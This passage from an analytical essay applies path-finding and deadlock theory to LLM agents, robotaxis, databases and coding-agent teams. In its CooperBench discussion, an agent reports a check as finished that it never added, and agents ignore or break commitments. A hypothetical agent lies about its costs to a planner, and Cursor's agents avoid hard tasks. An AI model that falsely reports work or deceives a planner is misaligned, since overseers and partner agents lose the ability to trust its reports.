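which is always below 1. The chance that they all choose the same target can be 1, because they can all put their whole probability on one target. With two agents and two options, the limit on differing is 1/2, as at the junction. With eight targets it is 7/8 for one step, but two agents that have to collect all eight in four steps, without ever choosing the same one, succeed at most 27 percent of the time.

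Similarity therefore helps when agents must give the same answer and hurts when they must give different ones. Two agents that choose independently can be certain of agreeing only if they have the same probability of choosing each option. They can be certain of differing only if each avoids every option that the other might choose.

Giving identical agents different labels doesn't break the symmetry unless they also know how to use the labels. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model collect eight targets in ten steps. In one version of the task, only one agent could take a target at a time. When the models always gave their most probable answer, the pair didn't complete a single episode of this version, even with one copy called "Leader" and the other "Follower". The labels didn't specify which targets each copy should take.

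In the main tests, with some randomness in the answers, the copies succeeded in 40.7 percent of episodes when they had to divide the targets and 96.7 percent when they had to meet. Asking each copy to predict the other raised the success rate for dividing the targets to 72.7 percent but lowered the rate for meeting to 86.7 percent. The predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time when the copies had to meet, but only about 30 percent when they had to divide the targets. A copy that assumes the other will take target 1 may switch to target 2, but the other can reason the same way and switch too.

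Yuan and colleagues then told the copies to work out from the scene whether each target needed one agent or both. If the targets had to be divided, the copies were to put the targets in a common order and each take the share assigned to its role. Success rose to 99.3 percent when the copies had to divide the targets and 100 percent when they had to meet. Average success across these two versions and a mixture of them was 99.6 percent, compared with 71.1 percent when each copy tried to predict the other.

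In DPBench, advising the philosophers to predict what their neighbours would do worked much better, cutting deadlock from 90 to 5 percent. But that prompt also told them to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab forks at the same time, so it suggested an action as well as asking for a prediction.

### Competing for limited capacity

Sometimes a group needs some members to act and the rest to hold back. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied three or four language-model agents that repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource, such as power or bandwidth. The system was overloaded if requests exceeded capacity. The agents saw how many had asked in recent rounds but couldn't communicate. This is a version of the El Farol problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if it won't be too crowded.

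With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8 percent. If each agent had decided by coin toss, the expected rate would have been 31.25 percent.

Mori and Johnson attribute this to similar reasoning. If all the agents see that the bar was empty last night and conclude that it will be empty tonight, they all go. Suppose each of N agents asks with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ. The variance of the total number of requests is then

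Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With four agents, perfect correlation makes the variance of total demand four times as large as for independent agents. If p = 1/2, average demand equals capacity, but all four agents ask in half of the rounds and overload the system, while none ask in the other half.

This can't fully explain the 72.5 percent, because the larger models made too many requests, whether or not those requests coincided. An overload means at least three requests, so these models must have averaged at least 0.725 × 3 ≈ 2.2 requests per round, which is more than the capacity of two.

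In runs with three agents, the correlations were also small, at about 0.14 or less, even when all the agents had the same personality prompt. When capacity was one, groups of agents told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89 percent of rounds, while cautious groups did so in 25 percent. The agents in a group shared a general tendency to ask or hold back, but their choices hardly varied together from round to round. The comparison between larger and smaller models is uncertain too, because personalities and other settings varied between the runs.

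Adding randomness would help only if it also brought average demand down to the capacity. A rota would do better. If the four agents were numbered, 1 and 2 could ask in odd rounds and 3 and 4 in even rounds, which would use the full capacity every round without exceeding it. Mori and Johnson's agents didn't know who the others were and had no way to agree on a rota.

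## Whether the model's assumptions hold for software agents and vehicles

To apply path-finding results to AI agents that do real work, one has to assume six things about that work:

1. Resources are exclusive, so only one agent can use each at a time.
2. Agents hold one resource while they wait for another.
3. Nobody can take a resource away from the agent that holds it.
4. Agents act at the same time.
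5. The outcomes they want are compatible.
6. They all follow a protocol that the others know.

The first three assumptions are among Coffman's conditions for deadlock, and the rest come from the classical path-finding problem. How well all of them hold depends on what the agents share.

| Premise | Robots and vehicles | Files and databases | Computing quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive resources | Yes | Often not, because agents can work on copies | In total, but one unit is as good as another |
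| Hold and wait | Always, because a car has to be somewhere | Only if the software uses locks | Only if a job keeps its share while it waits |
| Nobody can take it away | Mostly, though people can move a stuck car | No, because locks can expire and programs can undo many changes | No, because the operator can stop a job |
| Acting at once | Yes | Yes, but with long gaps between reading and writing | Yes |
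| Compatible outcomes | Within one company's fleet | Usually, if all the agents work for one user | Often not, if several users share the quota |
| Known protocol | In a warehouse, but not between companies on a street | Only if the software enforces one | Yes, for the limit itself |

### Vehicles that block one another

Warehouse robots come closest to meeting all six assumptions. Zahrádka and colleagues explain that an operator can build the floor for the robots, which makes full information and central control possible. A company running vehicles on city streets can't design the streets for them.

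The best-documented case of driverless cars blocking one another happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer.

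Waymo (2026) later told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. It also said that the backlog began at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service an hour later.

The cars were in a queue rather than a deadlock, because the remote workers they were waiting for could act without any car moving first. Each car had to wait only because its worker was busy with others. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports city officials saying that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand, which fits the remaining 4 percent. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates how many the backlog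 caused.

A queue can do as much harm as a deadlock while it lasts. Video from the city's hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind stopped Waymos. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them might require moving particular cars first. Warehouse software can work out such an order from its dependency graph, but Smith suspects that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Waymo's remedy was to reduce requests for help by telling the whole fleet about a regional blackout, which it can now do, so that cars don't need to send one at each dark traffic light.

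Another San Francisco incident that month became known as the "Waymo standoff". KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* quotes the company as saying that two cars made "minor contact at low speed" while turning on a dead-end street. A third car couldn't get past. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*, the blockage lasted until an employee arrived. In path-finding terms, the two cars collided and then blocked the third as broken-down agents would.

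Incidents between companies come closer to deadlock. In October 2026 a bystander in Austin filmed a Waymo and a Zoox meeting head-on in a street narrowed by parked cars, with a Tesla Cybercab also involved. Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) calls it the first three-way showdown on film, after earlier ones between two cars. According to the bystander, quoted in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up to make room and then advanced again, without clearing the way.

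The Chinese report calls this a deadlock. If two cars each need the stretch of road the other occupies and neither backs up, they are in a circular wait. The Cybercab's movements look more like a livelock. But both terms mean the agents never get out by themselves, and a short video can't show that. The report also says that cars from different companies can't negotiate who goes first, whereas human drivers can use a glance or a gesture. So the sixth premise, a known protocol, fails here.

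A week later, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) described a Waymo that turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and a second Waymo. Path-finding guarantees don't cover this because they assume that every agent makes the moves its plan or rule allows.

### When the shared resource is a quota

In the blackout, the scarce resource was remote workers' time, which is more like a computing quota than a cell on a map. A quota limits how much computing a group may use, or how many requests it may send. Its units are interchangeable, so no agent needs the specific unit another holds. A per-minute quota also refills by itself. The likely failures are therefore overload, delay and starvation, as in Mori and Johnson's bar experiment.

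Deadlock is still possible if agents hold part of a quota while they wait for more. Suppose a service has four slots and each running job takes one. Four agents each fill a slot, start a helper and wait for its result. The helpers need slots too, but all four are taken, so nobody finishes. A time limit on jobs would break the deadlock, but any work the stopped job had done would be lost.

### Files can be copied

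Unlike a cell, a file can be copied, so ten agents can each work on their own copy. None of them has to wait for another, so they can't deadlock over the file. The conflict appears later, when somebody has to combine the copies.

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two things that can go wrong when agents share files without locks. In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a file and change different parts of it. Each then saves the whole file, so the second save erases the first agent's work. In a stale read, agent A reads a file that defines a function and starts writing code that uses it, while agent B renames the function. Both agents do their own task correctly, but A's code won't run because it uses the old name.

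In path finding, an agent decides and moves within one time step. A language-model agent may read a file and think for minutes before making a change that takes milliseconds, and other agents can alter the file many times in the meantime. Yang and colleagues argue that these long gaps make old database problems much worse for such agents.

The obvious protection is a lock, which stops other agents from changing a file while one agent is using it. But locks make files exclusive resources that agents may have to wait for, so deadlock becomes possible again.

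### How a database breaks a deadlock

A database groups reads and writes into transactions, each of which takes effect either completely or not at all. Under two-phase locking, a standard method, a transaction needs a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it writes. Several transactions can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock excludes everyone else. Transactions keep their locks until they finish, so two of them can end up waiting for each other. The database deals with this as follows:

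1. It draws an arrow from each waiting transaction to every transaction that holds a lock it needs.
2. If the arrows form a loop, it chooses one transaction in the loop as the victim.
3. It undoes the victim's changes and releases its locks, which lets another transaction continue.
4. It restarts the victim from the beginning.

Steps 1 and 2 are nearly the same as the test for distinguishing a deadlock from a queue of robots. Step 3 has no counterpart on a warehouse floor, because no program can lift a robot out of an aisle and put it back at its start.

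Restarting an ordinary transaction wastes a few milliseconds. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much is wasted when language-model agents restart. In one test, several services on a live computer cluster were running a faulty version of their software, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to make a trial copy of one of those services, using whatever version that service was running.

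Without coordination, agent A listed the faulty services before agent B's copy existed, and B read the faulty version before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the new copy had the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the correct version.

With locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds because each tried to change something the other had read. The system aborted B, A finished, and B started again. The result was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds the agents took when they ran one after the other.

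Optimistic control is an alternative that uses no locks. Each agent works freely, and the system checks for conflicts afterwards. If something an agent read has since changed, the agent has to start over. This prevents deadlock but can waste even more work. The same test took 63.7 seconds under optimistic control.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten pairs of tasks, with ten runs each. Speeds are relative to running the two agents one after the other.

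| Method | Speed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | Only 13% of runs had a correct result |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run, and 1.83 times the token cost |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | An agent misjudged a conflict in 5% of runs |

Each pair of tasks was designed to interfere, so these rates don't show how often agents deadlock in ordinary work. Locks did badly partly because agents read a lot before they start, and each thing they read adds a lock. Taking locks in an agreed order can prevent deadlock, as a rule about forks did for Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining philosophers, but an agent often doesn't know at the start which files it will need.

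CoAgent fixes the order of the agents in advance and lets them all work at once. When an agent changes something that a later one has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and, if so, repairs only the affected part of its work. In the test with the trial copy, B got a notification, corrected the version and kept the rest of its work. The run took 32.8 seconds.

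The fixed order is essential. Suppose x and y both start at 8, and one agent must set x to half of y while the other must set y to half of x. If they act in a fixed order, each agent acts once and they are done, whichever goes first. But if every change notifies the other agent, the first sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, the first corrects x to 1, and so on without end. Lyu and colleagues call this a livelock. The numbers are different every time, so a check for repeated configurations would miss it.

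### Actions that nobody can undo

Restarting a victim works only if the system can undo what the victim has done. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, every tool came with a prepared way to reverse its effects. Sent emails and payments can't be reversed this way. If the victim has already sent an email, it may send another when it restarts, and the recipient may have acted on the first.

These actions are like one-way edges on a map, because a bad choice can put a good outcome permanently out of reach. CoAgent therefore delays an irreversible action until every agent earlier in the order has finished. The wait slows the agent down but prevents it from acting on information that an earlier agent is about to change.

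Avoiding deadlock can mean discarding useful work, even when nothing irreversible has happened. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested locks and a form of optimistic control with agents that edited and reviewed the same material. In every session, both methods dropped the reviewer's contribution after the language model had produced it.

### Many coding agents in one repository

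Several teams have recently put many agents to work in a single repository, the shared store of a project's code, and have reported which failures occur.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, first gave its agents equal rank. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Cursor used a lock to keep two agents from claiming the same task. But agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Some tried to take a lock they already held, or changed the file without taking the lock.

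Cursor then switched to optimistic control, under which a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress. The design that worked split the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which each finished one task without coordinating with each other. Hundreds of workers could add to the same code with few conflicts. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week.

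Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 copies of Claude worked without a central planner. Each copy had its own clone of the repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git made the second choose another. Agents then merged their changes into the shared version. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, they had a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build the Linux kernel.

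Compiling the kernel caused the worst coordination problem. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test. The kernel was a single large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, and sixteen agents made no more progress than one. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with an established one, so that different agents found different bugs. The random selection broke the symmetry between the agents, as coin tosses do for identical agents at the junction.

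*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled test of the same kind of work, with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each had to add a feature to the same code. The features were compatible but usually affected the same lines. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

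Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features alone. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Both models are now more than a year old, so current models may do better. Besides not having to coordinate, the single agent had the advantage of reading both feature descriptions, while each member of a pair saw only its own.

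Most of these failures have a counterpart in path finding, but only one is a deadlock in which an agent's own wait completes the cycle of waiting agents.

| Failure | Project | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents change the same lines | CooperBench, compiler | Collision, discovered at the merge |
| All agents fix one bug and overwrite one another | Compiler | Collision, with duplicated work |
| An agent never releases its lock | Cursor | Deadlock without a circular wait, unless the lock expires |
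| An agent requests a lock it already holds | Cursor | Deadlock of one agent with itself, if the request makes it wait |
| Twenty agents do the work of two or three | Cursor | Slow progress in a queue |
| Agents avoid the hard tasks | Cursor | None of these |
| An agent reports work it hasn't done | CooperBench | None of these |
| Changes merge cleanly but don't work together | CooperBench | None of these |

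An agent that never releases its lock resembles one that has stopped at its goal and blocks another's path. Giving the lock an expiry time would let the other agents continue, but if the holder is only slow, two agents may end up working on the same task. Cursor made a similar tradeoff when it switched to optimistic concurrency control. Its agents no longer waited for one another, but their writes could be rejected.

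Automatic merging doesn't remove the need to divide the work. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) gave coding agents a shared workspace that merged all edits automatically, along with tools for claiming files and announcing what they were doing. They conclude that coordination was the key design choice, rather than the merging or the number of agents. However, they tested only a few tasks, and with equal computing, the shared workspace had only one clear advantage over agents that worked separately and merged at the end.

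### Agents that lie or refuse to yield

All these agents worked towards a common result, but agents that represent different owners may care only about their own results. Suppose each step costs agent 1 at the junction $1 and agent 2 $3. If agent 1 steps aside, it takes 4 steps and agent 2 takes 3, for a total cost of 4 × 1 + 3 × 3 = $13. If agent 2 steps aside instead, the total is 3 × 1 + 4 × 3 = $15. A planner given the true costs therefore has agent 1 step aside.

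Agent 1 can change this by lying about its cost per step. If it reports $5, the totals appear to be $29 and $27. The planner correctly picks the best plan for the costs it was given, so it now has agent 2 step aside. The lie saves agent 1 a dollar and costs agent 2 three dollars.

To make lying unprofitable, Friedrich and colleagues charge each agent for the extra cost it imposes on the others, compared with the plan that would have suited those others best. If both agents report honestly, agent 2 gets the quicker role and pays $1 for agent 1's extra step. If agent 1 lies, it gets the quicker role and saves $1 but pays $3 for agent 2's extra step, so it does better by telling the truth.

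This depends on the planner choosing the best available plan. If it only finds a fairly good one, a false report might lead it to a plan that leaves the liar better off, even after the payment. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so this is a serious obstacle. Friedrich and colleagues get around it by fixing a limited set of plans that the agents' reports can't influence, for instance by drawing planning orders at random and applying prioritised planning to each. The planner then picks the best plan in this set, so agents can't gain by lying, though there may be better plans outside the set.

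Friedrich and colleagues describe an earlier auction that sells whole paths and makes honest bidding each agent's best strategy, but it can handle only a few agents. They also describe a faster version that loses this property. In another earlier auction, agents about to collide bid for priority, but honest bidding is best only for agents that look no further than their next move. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) also designs payments for agents whose cost per step is private, so that each agent does best by reporting its cost truthfully, whatever the others do.

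An agent that reports honestly may still not follow its assigned path. Friedrich and colleagues assume that an agent will stay put if its path costs more than arriving is worth to it. This harms nobody in their model, because agents can wait in a private garage before they start. But at the junction, if agent 2 stays in c, it occupies agent 1's goal, and agent 1 can never arrive.

The completeness guarantees also don't hold if an agent disobeys. A warehouse operator can make its robots obey, and a database can block any access that breaks its rules, but on the street in Austin, no company could order another company's car to reverse.

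### Failures that have no place on the map

In path finding, a goal is a cell, and it is easy to check whether an agent is in it. Software tasks are harder to specify. In one CooperBench case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit and avoided overlapping changes, but their code failed because they never discussed which parameter values it should use. Khatua and colleagues call the first kind of agreement spatial and the second semantic. Path finding requires only spatial agreement, since any set of paths without conflicts is a solution.

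Agents can also give false reports. In another case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later marked it as finished, but the merged code didn't contain it. Its partner was working on a separate copy and couldn't verify the claim. In path finding, if a robot reports that it has left b when it hasn't, the next robot drives into it. But the schemes for late robots assume that such reports are true, and don't explain why an agent would send a false one.

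Goals can also change while the agents work. Yang and colleagues give an example in which one agent sends everyone a plan and a second agent corrects it, but a third has already started on the original plan by the time the correction arrives. Lifelong path finding allows new goals, but each is a specific cell that the planner knows about immediately, so the model doesn't cover a group in which some agents are still pursuing an old goal.

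### Is the model still useful?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication are problems of shared access, and that designers should treat them as such. The trial copy with the faulty version supports this argument. Each agent's steps were reasonable given what it had read, and Lyu and colleagues say that a stronger language model would not have acted differently. The fault was in the order of the reads and writes. Path finding is useful for finding this kind of fault because it models only what the agents occupy and when they move.

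CooperBench is the best evidence on the other side. Its agents had separate copies, so they couldn't deadlock over a file or overwrite each other while they worked, but they still failed most of the time. Messages reduced merge conflicts, especially when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed attempts by hand. In 42 percent, an agent ignored what its partner had clearly told it, in 32 percent, an agent broke a commitment, and in 26 percent, communication broke down. They conclude that agents need social intelligence.

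The disagreement is partly about labels. An earlier study put 36.9 percent of failures in a category called "inter-agent misalignment". Yang and colleagues treat this category as a sign of stale reads and inconsistent data, while Khatua and colleagues would probably explain many of the same cases by an agent's poor understanding of its partner. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) cites CooperBench as evidence that merge conflicts are a primary cause of failure, although fewer merge conflicts didn't lead to more success in that benchmark.

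A comparison that Yang and colleagues cite separates the two effects better. CAID, which gives each coding agent an isolated copy of the code and checks the changes when it merges them, scored 63.3 percent. A single agent scored 57.2 percent, and agents in a shared workspace scored 55.5 percent. Extra agents therefore helped or hurt depending on the rules for sharing, but even with CAID, more than a third of the work failed.

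Designers who use path finding as their only guide could therefore choose the wrong remedy, as Cursor's experience with locks shows. They can check whether a record of who held what, and when, would be enough to reveal the failure. Such a record would reveal a loop of locks or two cars face to face in a narrow street. If two features merge cleanly but use incompatible values, the record will show no fault, and only a test of the finished program will find the error.
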